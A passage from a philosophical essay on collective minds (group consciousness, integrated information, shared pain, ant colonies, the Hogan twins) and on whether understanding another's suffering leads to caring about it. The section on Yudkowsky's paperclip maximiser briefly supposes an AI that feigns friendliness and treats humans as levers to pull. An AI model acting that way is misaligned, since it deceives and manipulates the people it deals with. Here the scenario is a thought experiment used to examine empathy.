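3. Such aliens could have minds spread across separate objects, or made up of smaller animals.
4. The United States has the features that materialists use to explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.

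Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two invented species. Sirian supersquids can detach their limbs and send them across the sea, while light signals keep each squid's thinking unified. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The antheads appreciate Shakespeare, although no individual insect inside them knows who he is.

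For the fourth step, he compares how much information passes between neurons with how much passes between Americans. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, Americans also have about 100 trillion connections with one another. The country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example by holding a census.

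The philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, that a nation's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the connections between them. For example, if an anthead were controlled by two tiny conscious pilots who talked to each other, there would seem to be no reason to think that the anthead had a further mind of its own. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also come mostly from one subsystem in its brain, and that the United States has hundreds of millions of members exchanging vast amounts of information. His reply shows that a conscious being can rely on capable parts, but not that the connections between Americans do enough to produce another mind.

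Block and Schwitzgebel disagree about the second step. Block thinks it reasonable to suppose that our mental states depend on our particular psychology or nervous system. If a system differs greatly from us in both, we shouldn't assume that it has a mind just because somebody designed it to function like us. Schwitzgebel replies that it would be strange if only beings with neurons were conscious, and that Block doesn't explain what else could have the relevant feature of neurons.

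Schwitzgebel's premise is plausible for the antheads, who evolved to talk about their feelings without copying ours. The evidence is much weaker for the United States, because the people who write its statements of grief already know what grief is like and how to express it. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the country is conscious or only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't. Even if it were conscious, it might not be able to suffer. He declines to say what it feels like, if anything, for a country to enforce an embargo.

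### Rules against minds inside minds

A nested subject is a conscious being that is part of a larger conscious being. If nested subjects are impossible, a group and its members can't both feel pain.

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam (1967) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and that an organism that can feel pain must not divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain. He said he added this second condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain, but he gave no independent reason to think that a swarm couldn't feel pain as a single thing.

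Block found a problem with such rules. If an organism that feels pain can't have *any* part that feels pain, then someone with a sentient parasite can't feel pain. The rule could instead forbid only sentient parts that are important to how the whole works. To test this version, Block imagines intelligent creatures smaller than electrons, who fly tiny spaceships in patterns that imitate ordinary particles. A human settler eats food and breathes air made of these ships, and after a few years they make up most of her body. Her neurons work just as before. The rule implies that she has stopped feeling pain, which is hard to believe. So Block's doubt about the nation of China doesn't come simply from its parts having minds.

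The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a more precise rule, based on how much information a system specifies about itself as a whole beyond what its separate parts specify. To calculate this, one finds the way of dividing the system that would remove the least information, and measures how much it would remove. Two people who never interact score zero as a pair, because separating them removes no information.

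Many overlapping systems can score above zero, such as a brain, half of that brain, and a group of people that includes the brain's owner. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets out the theory's exclusion postulate, under which only the highest-scoring of a set of overlapping systems is conscious. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) bases this on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". But a small hill on the side of a mountain still exists, and it isn't clear why consciousness should be different.

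The postulate probably implies, as most people would expect, that a company's employees are conscious and the company isn't, because each employee's brain is much more integrated than the staff as a group. But Schwitzgebel points out that a large enough election, with many ballot measures and the right organisation, could make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain. A single postal ballot could be enough to raise it above that level, and the voters would then all lose consciousness while continuing to talk and behave as before.

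A person in a linked collective could similarly burn her hand and scream without feeling anything, only because the network was slightly more integrated than her brain. Nobody can currently check this, because researchers can calculate exact integration scores only for small systems. According to *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026), no earlier work had proved that any system satisfies the exclusion postulate.

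One could also keep the measure of integrated information and drop the exclusion rule. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (2017), which applied the measure to groups of people and computers, treats exclusion as a philosophical position and proposes a version of the theory that weakens or drops it. Conscious people could then belong to a conscious group. François Kammerer defends another way of excluding group minds in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that Kammerer's principle may not exclude real groups, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it seems ad hoc. A rule against nested subjects needs better support than the oddness of group minds, because whether such minds can exist is the point in dispute.

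### One pain with two owners

The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues in *Combining Minds* (2019) that minds can be parts of other minds. On this view, which Roelofs calls combinationism, a conscious being's experiences are sometimes just a combination of the experiences of the smaller conscious beings that make it up.

In *1. Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, Roelofs answers the objection that experiences are private by arguing that privacy may apply only between beings that don't overlap. A stranger can't have my headache, but perhaps a part of me can, or a larger being that contains me.

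*2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* considers a person and her brain. The person is conscious, and it seems natural to say that her brain is too. But she isn't identical to her brain, because she also has legs. Roelofs concludes that she and her brain are two subjects who share one stream of experience. The solar system also contains her brain, but it doesn't share her experiences, because her brain has almost no influence on what the solar system does.

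Roelofs uses this contrast to explain when experiences are shared. A whole has a part's experience to the extent that the experience is sensitive to the rest of the whole, coordinated with it and able to control it. Suppose two brains, one in the head and one in the foot, run a body together. Roelofs would count three subjects: each brain, with its own experiences, and the whole, with the experiences of both.

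By this standard, a company hardly shares the pain of the worker whose foot was under the crate, because her pain has little effect on most of what the company does. A Borg-like collective might share a drone's pain if the pain immediately affected how all the other drones behaved. Roelofs thinks Block's nation would be conscious, but leaves the question open for real nations. Schwitzgebel (2021) explains in a review of *Combining Minds* that, on this view, a loosely organised group might have no consciousness, or only a very indeterminate mixture of its members' conflicting experiences.

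Roelofs compares consciousness to mass. A 70-kilogram person and her 1.5-kilogram brain don't weigh 71.5 kilograms together. Similarly, a person and her brain can both have a headache without there being two headaches. Roelofs also accepts panpsychism, the view that even the simplest physical things are conscious, and *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* (2019) accepts the result that there are indefinitely many overlapping conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel finds panpsychism too implausible to accept, but the account of shared pain doesn't require it.

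Roelofs admits to having no developed theory of what makes shared experiences belong to a *unified* mind, and notes that two well-trained people could control a robot together without their experiences becoming much more unified than those of people in ordinary social life. A unified mind would find despair as hard to share as an all-knowing God would. If one member sees no way out of a burning building and another knows about a back door, a mind with both members' experiences could hardly despair as the first does. It could more easily share the pain of a burned hand, because the hand hurts whether or not one knows about the door.

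### Who feels the burn?

Suppose a thousand people have linked their brains, and one of them, Mara, burns her hand on a stove. The meaning of "an individual's suffering" inside the collective depends on who can feel the burn.

If only the members can feel, Mara is in pain and the collective isn't. The collective may pull her hand away and send someone with a bandage, but it does so as a group agent. The other members may share her pain through the link, but no subject beyond the members feels it. In this case, "an individual's suffering" has its ordinary meaning.

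If only the collective can feel, Mara no longer suffers as a separate person. When she burns her hand, the collective feels a burn in one of its two thousand hands. The hive queen may have thought of her workers this way. This is hard to believe about Mara if her brain still responds to burns as it did before the link, but easier if the link replaced the processes in her brain that used to make burns hurt.

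If a collective mind and its members can both feel, they might share one pain, as Roelofs suggests, or they might suffer separately. An insect inside an anthead could be in agony while the anthead enjoyed a play, and the anthead could grieve for a friend without any of its insects feeling grief. "An individual's suffering" could then mean either the member's pain or the whole's, and the whole might know nothing of its members' pain.

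If neither the collective nor its members can feel, the burn is only damage. This would be true of an insect colony if the insects had no feelings and organising them into a colony didn't create any. Any suffering the colony encountered would belong to outsiders.

A collective may not know which of these descriptions fits it. If it feels the burn, it knows that something hurts, but it may not be able to tell whether Mara feels it separately. Humans have the same difficulty. Each half of a person's brain might have its own experiences, and she couldn't find out just by paying attention to how she feels.

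## How a collective mind could represent one individual's suffering

Even if Mara's collective can feel things as a whole, it may learn nothing about the burn when she burns her hand. That depends on what the link passes on from her and how it combines her signals with those of the other 999 members. No link carries signals from a human who never joined the collective, so it would have to work out from her words and behaviour that she is suffering, much as humans judge from an octopus's behaviour whether it is suffering.

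### What an average hides

Suppose each member's brain rates its own suffering from 0 to 100, and a given rating means the same for everyone. In one colony of 1,000, a single member is at 100 and the rest are at 0. In another, all 1,000 members are at 0.1, which might be a barely noticeable itch. The ratings add up to 100 in both colonies, so both average 0.1. A collective that receives only the average, or only the total, can't tell the two colonies apart. If it feels the average, it will feel a faint itch while one member is in agony.

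The problem gets worse as the collective grows. In a colony of a million, one member at 100 raises the average by 0.0001, which may be too little for the whole to notice. Pleasure can also hide suffering. If the link counts pleasure as negative suffering, a hundred members at −1 each cancel out one member at 100, and the whole receives 0.

The link could pass on the highest rating instead. The collective would then receive 100 from the first colony and 0.1 from the second, so it would know that somebody in the first was in agony. But it would also receive 100 if all thousand members were in agony. Sending the average as well would settle this case, because an average of 0.1 means that only one member can be at 100. But if the average were 0.2, two members might be in agony, or one might be in agony and many others in mild discomfort. Even with both numbers, the collective would not know which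 members were suffering.

To identify which member is suffering, the collective needs signals tagged with their source. Human bodies work largely this way. A splinter in one finger hurts in that finger, and it doesn't hurt less because the other nine are comfortable. The collective could also keep a separate record for each member. It would have to store a thousand numbers instead of one, but it could then see how long Mara's burn had lasted and whether it was getting worse.

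A record that rates Mara's suffering at 100 gives only its intensity, not what a burn feels like or even that she has one. A tagged signal may also reach only the members closest to her, who could bandage her hand without the signal reaching the collective as a whole.

### What injured ants get from their colonies

Ant colonies seem to work like this. *Megaponera analis*, an African ant that eats only termites, hunts in groups of several hundred, and termite soldiers injure some of the ants on most raids. After the fight, other ants carry the injured home. *Saving the injured* (Frank, Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) reports that when researchers made 60 of these carried ants walk home alone, 19 died, compared with 2 of 20 healthy ants. Spiders were the main cause of death. Ants that nestmates carried hardly ever died on the way, and 38 of 40 marked ants turned up on later raids.

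The colony rescues about 9 to 15 ants a day, roughly as many as it produces, and the researchers estimate from a model that rescue allows a colony to be 28.7 per cent larger. More generally, biologists explain rescue among ants by kin selection, in which helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, a 2026 paper, puts the number of ant species in which rescue is known at 25.

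The rescuers respond to a scent. Injured ants release two sulphur compounds from glands in their jaws, and when Frank and colleagues spread the contents of these glands on healthy ants, nestmates carried these ants home too. Workers attacked injured ants from other colonies, and they ignored injured nestmates on the way to a raid.

The ants in the worst condition may get no help. *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair, 2018) found that nestmates neither rescued nor treated ants that had lost five limbs, because these ants did not respond to their helpers. Lightly injured ants behaved "more injured" when nestmates were near. Inside the nest, workers can tell which wounds are infected and treat them with antimicrobial substances from another gland. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*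 reports that this treatment reduces deaths among infected ants by 90 per cent.

Florida carpenter ants lack that gland and sometimes amputate instead. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024) infected upper-leg wounds in 24 ants. Nestmates bit off the whole leg in 21 cases, and all 21 ants survived, while the other three died. Nestmates never amputated for lower-leg wounds, but spent longer licking them. The researchers found a reason for the difference when they amputated legs themselves an hour after infection. This saved ants with upper-leg wounds but came too late for those with lower-leg wounds, probably because the bacteria spread faster from the lower leg.

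The carpenter ants amputated legs with sterile upper-leg wounds about as often as those with infected ones. The University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025) reports that a related African species also removes injured legs whether or not they are infected, and that this more than doubles the survival of injured workers. By the time an infection becomes apparent, amputation can no longer stop it.

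In the invasive garden ant, a sick pupa can give off a scent that leads workers to kill it. Workers tear open the cocoons of pupae that have a deadly fungal infection, then bite and disinfect them, which kills the pupae before the fungus can spread. *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that infected worker pupae produced more of two scent compounds, but only when workers were present, so the change was not just a side effect of illness. Workers also unpacked healthy pupae more often after the researchers coated them with the scent, though for worker pupae this result was barely significant. Queen pupae did not give the signal, and they could control the infection. The colony loses a pupa that would probably have died anyway and avoids an outbreak. The worker pupa would never have had offspring, but its death protects relatives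 that share its genes.

These compounds hardly evaporate, so workers have to be very close to a pupa to detect them. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* suggests that this helps them find the infected one in a pile. Ants also spread a blended colony odour by grooming and sharing food, but like an average, this blend can't show which ant is ill.

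None of this is evidence that the ants understand suffering. *Megaponera* workers carried healthy ants home because the ants smelled injured, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the workers realised their mistake. A paramedic who discovered that a patient was an actor covered in fake blood would stop treating him. Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades* quotes Frank as saying that ants do not help "out of the goodness of their hearts". The experiments show that rescue doesn't require empathy, but they don't show that ants have none.

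There is even less evidence that the colony as a whole represents an injury. One ant meets another that smells injured and picks it up. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the colony tracks how many ants return injured, let alone how any of them feels.

### Two sisters and one headache

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, are more closely linked. Their neurosurgeon believes that a thin band of tissue connects their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most signals from the senses. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) describes five days with the girls when they were four. When Krista gulped down some juice, Tatiana, who was not looking at her, put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" In an early video, one baby cries while someone pricks the other for a blood test.

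*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) discusses two incidents from a television documentary. In the first, Krista says "my sister has a headache", and then both girls howl at the same moment. An interviewer asks which of them gets the headache, and Tatiana answers that both do. In the second, Tatiana lands on her bottom in a sledging accident, and both girls cry. Krista later says that she felt it but it didn't hurt her, and agrees that she was crying because her sister was hurt.

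The evidence about the twins is informal. Cochrane knew of no thorough scientific report on them in any academic journal, and the existing accounts don't always match. According to Dominus, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. In Cochrane's account, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista tries to stop her eating it.

Even perfect observations might not show whether the girls have one headache between them or two similar ones. Cochrane thinks they probably do share some experiences. He believes each part of an experience depends on activity in a particular part of the brain, so the same activity could give both girls the same sensation. He compares this to two people who share the experience of the note D, but hear different chords because one hears it with an F sharp and the other with an F natural.

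Sharing a headache in this way would let Krista understand very well what it is like. But she could have the headache without knowing that Tatiana had it too. When she said that her sister had a headache, she must have had some further clue, perhaps where the pain seemed to be or how Tatiana was behaving.

The sledging accident suggests that the reverse can also happen. Krista knew that her sister was hurt, but what she felt didn't hurt. Cochrane suggests that Krista may have felt the sensation of her sister's pain without its unpleasantness, which would make her a little like a patient with pain asymbolia. However, a child's remark on television is weak evidence for this.

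### Recognising a pain as someone else's

The philosophers Max Scheler and Edith Stein thought that empathy requires more than having the same feeling as someone else. In *On the Problem of Empathy* (1917), Stein considers a friend who tells her that he has lost his brother. She becomes aware of the grief as his rather than her own. Lipps had claimed that a spectator absorbed in an acrobat's movements becomes one with the acrobat. Stein objected that such a spectator would no longer be aware of anyone else's experience.

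Scheler similarly argued in *The Nature of Sympathy* that feeling for someone requires two people who remain distinct, so he separated it both from catching a feeling and from losing oneself in another person. He allowed that two parents standing beside their dead child may feel a single grief together, but he thought that nobody could share a bodily pain in this way. If Cochrane is right about the Hogans, Scheler was wrong about bodily pain, but his main point still holds because the twins know that there are two of them.

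A fully merged mind might not know this about itself and Mara. Suppose the collective feels Mara's burn exactly as a person feels a burn on their own hand. It would know what the burn is like but take the pain to be its own. Churchland, whom Danaher and Petersen quote, expected people linked in the way he proposed to know one another "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". The collective could react instantly to the burn without ever thinking that Mara is in pain.

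A collective that thinks the burn is only its own has overlooked nobody if Mara no longer feels anything separately, but if she does, its mistake could be disastrous for her. It could stop its own pain by cutting off the signals from her, much as an anaesthetic stops a toothache, and she would go on suffering without its knowledge.

However, the collective can learn that the pain is also someone else's from evidence other than the feeling itself. If the signal has a tag, and the collective knows that brains like Mara's usually feel burns, it can conclude that she is probably suffering too. Scheler and Stein would call this inference, not empathy, but it would be enough to show the collective that cutting her off wouldn't cure her pain. Their objection is therefore most serious for a mind so completely merged that it no longer tracks where its feelings come from.

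### Mistaking a person for a part

A collective could also mistake a human city for a single mind and its residents for replaceable parts. Humans don't mourn the skin cells they lose when they wash their hands. A collective that thought of its own members this way could easily draw the same conclusion about humans after seeing thousands of similar bodies follow the same routes through a city, with others taking over the work of those that disappeared. SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we’re already part of a hive mind* suggests that a hive mind might not notice individual humans at all, just as we don't notice when a dozen of our neurons stop cooperating.

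A collective mind would be mistaken to dismiss a human's suffering because the human can be replaced like a skin cell. Whether something else can do an individual's job is a separate question from whether that individual can suffer. A hospital can replace a nurse who breaks her wrist, but her wrist still hurts. A better reason for humans not to worry about their skin cells is that the cells have no nervous system and show no sign of feeling anything. The collective should look for signs of feeling in humans before treating them like skin cells.

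An injury can have lasting effects on an individual ant, even if its colony can easily replace it. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, cut off the end of one leg in some black garden ants and tested them on a gradually warming plate. Four days later, the injured ants sped up at 36°C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38°C. People with nerve injuries can become similarly sensitive, so that mild warmth hurts. The results for burned ants were less consistent, and by the same measure they reacted only at 40°C. The study doesn't prove that ants feel pain, but its results can be surprising if ants are like the cells of a single body, because injured ants might then be expected to react less as individuals.

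Humans would give the collective much more evidence. If a woman burns herself on a stove, she will avoid it afterwards, while a neighbour who doesn't know about the burn will not. In a hive that shared everything its members learned, both would avoid it. If the collective took the woman from her city to an island, she would still make plans and protect her hand, unlike a severed finger. This suggests that if anyone suffers from the burn, it is the woman and not the city. To find out whether she does suffer, the collective could ask her or use tests like those researchers use on octopuses.

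### Reasoning from its own suffering

A collective that can suffer as a whole can start from its own suffering. Suppose a drought has killed a third of its members, and the whole felt terrible for months. It then knows what it is like to feel bad and be unable to make the feeling stop. On the looser reading of "close", that experience may be close enough to human suffering to give the collective some idea of how a burn feels.

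A collective mind should compare a human to the whole collective. A burned hand is then more like harm to some of its members, and her death is like the death of all of them. If a collective of a thousand members compared her to just one of them, her death would seem to it like losing a thousandth of itself.

Even with the right comparison, the collective could badly misjudge how much something hurts. If its own suffering is roughly proportional to the number of members harmed, it might expect a human's pain to be proportional to the size of the injury, but a kidney stone a few millimetres wide can hurt more than a broken arm. It would need human reports to correct this mistake. Some human suffering may also have no counterpart in its life. A collective that can spread pain across its members, or let some rest while others cope, may find it hard to imagine a woman alone at night with a pain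 that nobody else can take over for an hour.

A collective mind might learn more about an individual's suffering from its members' memories than from its own suffering. A member such as Mara may remember burning herself as a child when nobody else was at home. If the collective can draw on that memory, it doesn't have to infer what a burn is like from its own experience of a drought. A group agent that feels nothing as a whole could still consult her, but it would be relying on her understanding. Members who had always been connected would have no such memories, but the collective could disconnect one of them for a month and ask her about it when she returned. By then she would be back in the company of 999 others, which may make her loneliness hard to remember.

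## Whether understanding suffering leads to caring about it

Suppose Mara's collective has learned from her memories what it is like to burn a hand with nobody around to help, and it then sees a human stranger burn her hand. The collective may know how much the burn hurts and still do nothing.

Some philosophers argue that anyone who fully understood another's suffering would want it to end, or would be irrational not to. Others think understanding and caring are separate abilities that tend to occur together in humans.

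### Putting oneself in the sufferer's place

R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that we can't fully know what someone is suffering without acquiring a wish of our own. His argument is roughly this:

1. To know fully what someone is suffering, I must imagine it as she experiences it, including how much she wants it to stop.
2. If I do this, I will want, as strongly as she does, not to suffer that way if I were in her position and had her desires.
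3. A moral judgement about her situation must apply to every situation exactly like it, including an imaginary one in which I am in her position.

So if I make a moral judgement about what should happen to her, I must give her wish as much weight as if it were my own.

Hare gives the example of a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. The cyclist would slightly prefer that nobody moved it. If the driver fully imagines this preference, he will acquire an equally slight wish that nobody move the bicycle if he were the cyclist. His wish to park is stronger, so he may move it. If an injured cyclist were lying there instead, and moving her at all would put her in agony, he would have to park somewhere else.

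Premise 2 is most plausible for suffering. If a man said he knew exactly what a kidney stone feels like but didn't care whether he would have to go through it in the patient's place, we would doubt that he knew. The premise is less plausible for other desires. Someone might understand an addict's craving perfectly yet hope that, if he ever became addicted, nobody would give him the drug.

Even if premise 2 is true, the wish it describes is about oneself. A torturer could sincerely want not to be tortured if he were the prisoner, and carry on because he isn't. Premise 3 would stop him only if he made moral judgements, and Hare accepted that an amoralist, who makes none, could avoid the conclusion without contradicting himself. So on Hare's account, understanding suffering leads to concern only in someone who also makes moral judgements. A very different mind might be excellent at imagining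 human pain and still make none.

### Whether a pain is bad only for its owner

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), tried to show that even a torturer has a reason to stop. If a stranger on a bus is standing on your foot, you probably resent it as well as dislike it, because you think he has a reason to move. His reason must be that somebody is in pain, not that the foot is *yours*, since to him you are just somebody on a bus. So you would have the same reason to move if you were standing on his foot.

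*The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026) explains the distinction behind this argument, which is between objective and subjective reasons. An objective reason can be stated without referring to the person who has it, such as "this would end someone's pain". A subjective reason, such as "this would end *my* pain", is a reason only for a particular person. Nagel argued that someone who recognises only subjective reasons can't consistently believe that other minds are as real as his own. When he thinks of himself as one person among many, he has to conclude that his pain gives people in general no reason to do anything, although he is certain that he has a reason to end it.

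An egoist can reply that everyone has a reason to end their own pain and nobody has a reason to end anyone else's. This view treats all people alike and doesn't deny that their pains are real. The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a related objection in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A man might have a strong sense of other people's reality, and strong sympathy for them, without thinking of himself as merely "someone". He would fall short of the impersonal altruism Nagel wanted, but he would hardly be a solipsist, a person who believes that only his own mind exists.

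Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons are objective, but he kept it for pain. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argues that a pain is bad because of how it feels, regardless of whose it is. A patient who wakes from surgery in agony, too confused to remember who she is, still has a reason to want the pain to stop. The egoist can reply that she knows the pain is hers, even if she can't remember who she is. But Nagel's view seems closer to what people believe, since few of us think that a stranger's agony is bad only for the stranger.

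But recognising a reason is different from acting on it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* discusses people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that some of these patients make ordinary moral judgements without any motivation to act on them. Her opponents can reply that the patients only repeat what they learned before the injury and no longer fully mean it. If Roskies is right, a collective mind could accept all of Nagel's argument without being motivated to take the stranger's hand off the stove.

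### The egoist as a solipsist in denial

Luke Roelofs, whose account of shared pain came up in connection with collective minds, has recently defended a more ambitious version of Nagel's idea. In *Empathic Reason*, Roelofs (2026) argues that not caring about others is irrational because it means treating them as less real than oneself. What Nagel drew from the nature of reasons, Roelofs draws from the way we understand minds. Together with an earlier essay, the argument goes roughly like this:

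1. We can understand another mind as a mind only by imagining its point of view.
2. Imagining another's suffering fully and accurately would make us want to end it, and would justify our wanting this.
3. If we know how accurate imagining would change our desires, we should change them now, even if we never do the imagining.

Therefore, anyone who understands that others suffer, and doesn't want to help them at all, is irrational.

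The third premise comes from *Actually Imagining and Foreseeing Imagining* (Roelofs, 2018). Roelofs starts with uncontroversial uses of imagination, such as forming a justified belief that a table will fit through my doorway by picturing it there, or a justified wish for one of two offices by imagining myself in each. Roelofs then describes a man who benefits from an arrangement that greatly harms a woman. The man knows he would want to give up the benefits if he vividly imagined her side of it, so he avoids imagining it.

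Roelofs is inclined to think that this man should already want to change the arrangement, but was unsure how many readers would agree and asked them for objections. One alternative is that the man is under no rational pressure from imagining that he hasn't done. Another is that he can foresee the result of that imagining only because he already cares about her a little, and this concern gives him his reason to act. The second alternative is a serious rival because it would explain why he avoids thinking about her. If it is right, a mind with no concern to begin with would have no reason to act.

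If the argument works, a consistent egoist has false or irrational beliefs about other minds. Roelofs calls him a "solipsist in denial", who treats other minds as useful fictions and people as props in a game of make-believe. An actor can learn that the king is furious in the third act and use this to time his exit, without believing that anyone is angry. The egoist similarly uses "she is in agony" to predict that she will scream. Someone who cares about only some people is inconsistent on this view, because he treats some minds as real and others as props.

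The conclusion doesn't require anyone to imagine others perfectly. According to Roelofs, a moral person does what her best *estimate* of perfect empathy would tell her to do. This matters for minds that differ a lot, since their imaginings will often be wrong. In *Simulation trouble and gender trouble* (2024), Roelofs distinguishes three ways in which imagining another person can fail, using differences of gender as the example:

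- The imaginer may lack an ingredient. Someone who has never breastfed may not know the particular pain it can cause.
- The imaginer may have the ingredients but be unable to combine them. A person who loves the Olympics for its elegant movement can't simply transfer that love to ice hockey, which isn't elegant in that way.
- The imaginer may combine the right ingredients but get the experience wrong because her own life has given them a different background.

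Roelofs thinks missing ingredients are the hardest problem to solve but usually matter least. To understand a mother whose breastfeeding hurts, one mainly needs to know what the pain means to her and how it affects the rest of her life, and having felt other pains may be enough to imagine that. This optimism is reasonable for humans, who share many ingredients, but less so for a collective that has never been alone, because loneliness shapes a lonely person's whole life and the collective would be missing more than one sensation.

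### A mind that doesn't need to imagine

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the first premise in his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009). He agrees that humans understand one another by simulation, because a brain is too complicated for us to work out from scratch. He calls this "empathy" and reserves "sympathy" for hurting when someone else hurts. But he argues that a differently built mind might not need to put itself into a similar state to understand a human. It could run a separate model of the human, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and keep the results apart from its own goals.

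Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to create as many paperclips as possible. While it still needs human help, it predicts what will make humans friendly and does that. It might display a smile, but it doesn't feel happy when humans smile, or even when it makes paperclips. Yudkowsky suggests we imagine ourselves as the AI sees us, as a useful machine with levers, some of which produce coins and one of which might fire a bullet. The AI has to pull the levers in the right order, and it can do so without thinking of the machine as having feelings.

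Yudkowsky also has an explanation of why humans are different. A parent who winces when her child winces will help the child in many kinds of trouble, without needing a separate instinct for each. Natural selection could produce this reaction easily because brains could already simulate others. The same reaction later helped people keep allies, since someone who winces when his friends wince will avoid angering them. Yudkowsky relies heavily on mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. Researchers have recorded these mainly for actions like grasping, and their part in human sympathy is disputed, but his evolutionary explanation could be right even if they play no part.

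Roelofs can accept this history. In an interview with Sentientism, a project that promotes compassion for all sentient beings, Roelofs suggests that empathy may have arisen as a side effect of predicting others, together with mothers' commitment to their young. People learned to count partly because it was useful for trade, but arithmetic is just as binding on someone who has no interest in trading. Similarly, evolution might explain how we came to care without showing that caring is rationally optional.

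Roelofs would do better to reply that the paperclip maximiser has not understood a mind at all. It has an excellent model of human behaviour, in which "pain" is the name of a lever. This is almost exactly what Roelofs means by treating minds as useful fictions, and Yudkowsky's description of the machine with levers supports the comparison. But if the machine can predict every scream, plea and word about pain, its failure to understand people may never cause it to make a mistake. Roelofs would then have to show that the machine is irrational in some way that it would have a reason to care about.

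Neither Nagel nor Yudkowsky emphasises a middle possibility, in which the machine believes, correctly and on good evidence, that human pain feels bad to humans. Its model of humans would then include a fact about their experience, not only ways to influence their behaviour. Someone who accepts Nagel's view of pain will think that the machine now has a reason to help. Yudkowsky can accept that the belief is true and point out that it has no effect on a system that chooses actions only by how many paperclips they produce. It is a separate question whether a mind without feelings could be moved to help by such a belief, perhaps because it follows a principle.

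### Feeling another's pain and wanting to help

Even if we grant Yudkowsky his paperclip maximiser, premise 2 could still be true of minds that do imagine others. Some philosophers define full understanding in a way that makes it almost inseparable from concern. *Compassionate Moral Realism*, a review of Colin Marshall's book of that name, describes two people who find a wombat struggling to free its leg from a steel trap. Rahman is pained by the sight and moved to help. Rupert feels no pain and watches Rahman with cool curiosity. Marshall thinks Rupert may know all the relevant facts but isn't fully "in touch" with the wombat's pain. *Empathy vs Compassion* (Bollen and Marshall, 2024) describes compassion as a state that matches another's, typically being pained by their pain.

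Marshall's claim is weaker than Roelofs's, because on Marshall's view Rupert is missing something but isn't irrational. It also gives Rupert an odd reason to feel compassion, which is that doing so would put him in better touch with reality. A better reason seems to be that a wombat has its leg in a trap, which Rupert can already see.

Feeling distressed by someone's pain doesn't always lead to helping, either. Rahman could stop his own discomfort by walking away. In 1981, Daniel Batson and his colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish this kind of personal distress from concern for the other person. Forty-four women watched another student, "Elaine", who appeared to be suffering badly from a series of electric shocks. Each woman could offer to take the remaining shocks herself. Half had learned that Elaine's interests and values were similar to their own, which the researchers expected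 to increase their concern for her. The other half had learned that Elaine's were different. Some of the women could leave soon if they didn't help, while others would have to keep watching.

Among the women who could leave, 91 per cent of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to help, compared with 18 per cent of those who thought she wasn't. Among the women who would have to keep watching, the figures were 82 and 64 per cent. So those who thought Elaine was unlike them seem to have helped mainly when they couldn't otherwise avoid watching her suffer. Those who thought she was like them mostly helped even when they could easily leave, as one would expect if they wanted *her* pain to end.

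Each group had only 11 women, and the result has other explanations. Someone who feels close to Elaine might help because she would feel guilty if she left, or because she thinks of Elaine as partly herself. Batson and others ran many later experiments to separate these motives, and psychologists still disagree about some of them. Elaine differed from the participants only in her interests and values. Everyone in the study could presumably imagine an electric shock equally well, so the experiment suggests that similarity can affect concern without affecting understanding.

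In *Book Symposium*, Roelofs recognises the difficulty posed by someone who takes another's perspective and feels no warmth at all, and asks Heidi Maibom, who wrote *The Space Between* (2022), whether such a person has really empathised. Maibom is inclined to say that a torturer hasn't, because he can learn from the outside what hurts people without seeing anything from his victim's point of view. In other cases, she thinks, empathy does produce some concern, but a stronger motive outweighs it, as when we take a frightened pet to the vet.

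Both answers are plausible for many real cases, but together they make the claim very hard to test. If someone doesn't help, we can say either that he didn't take the other's perspective or that he did but something else mattered more to him. Some sadists are also a problem for Maibom, since they may want to feel a little of their victim's anguish in order to enjoy it. To find out whether someone can fully understand suffering without caring about it, researchers would need people who lack concern and an independent measure of what those people understand.

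### What people with psychopathy understand

In popular accounts, people with psychopathy understand perfectly well what other people feel but don't care, so they seem to be the obvious counterexample to the idea that understanding suffering leads to caring about it. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, shallow emotions, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Clinicians assess it from interviews and records, using a checklist that gives a score from 0 to 40.

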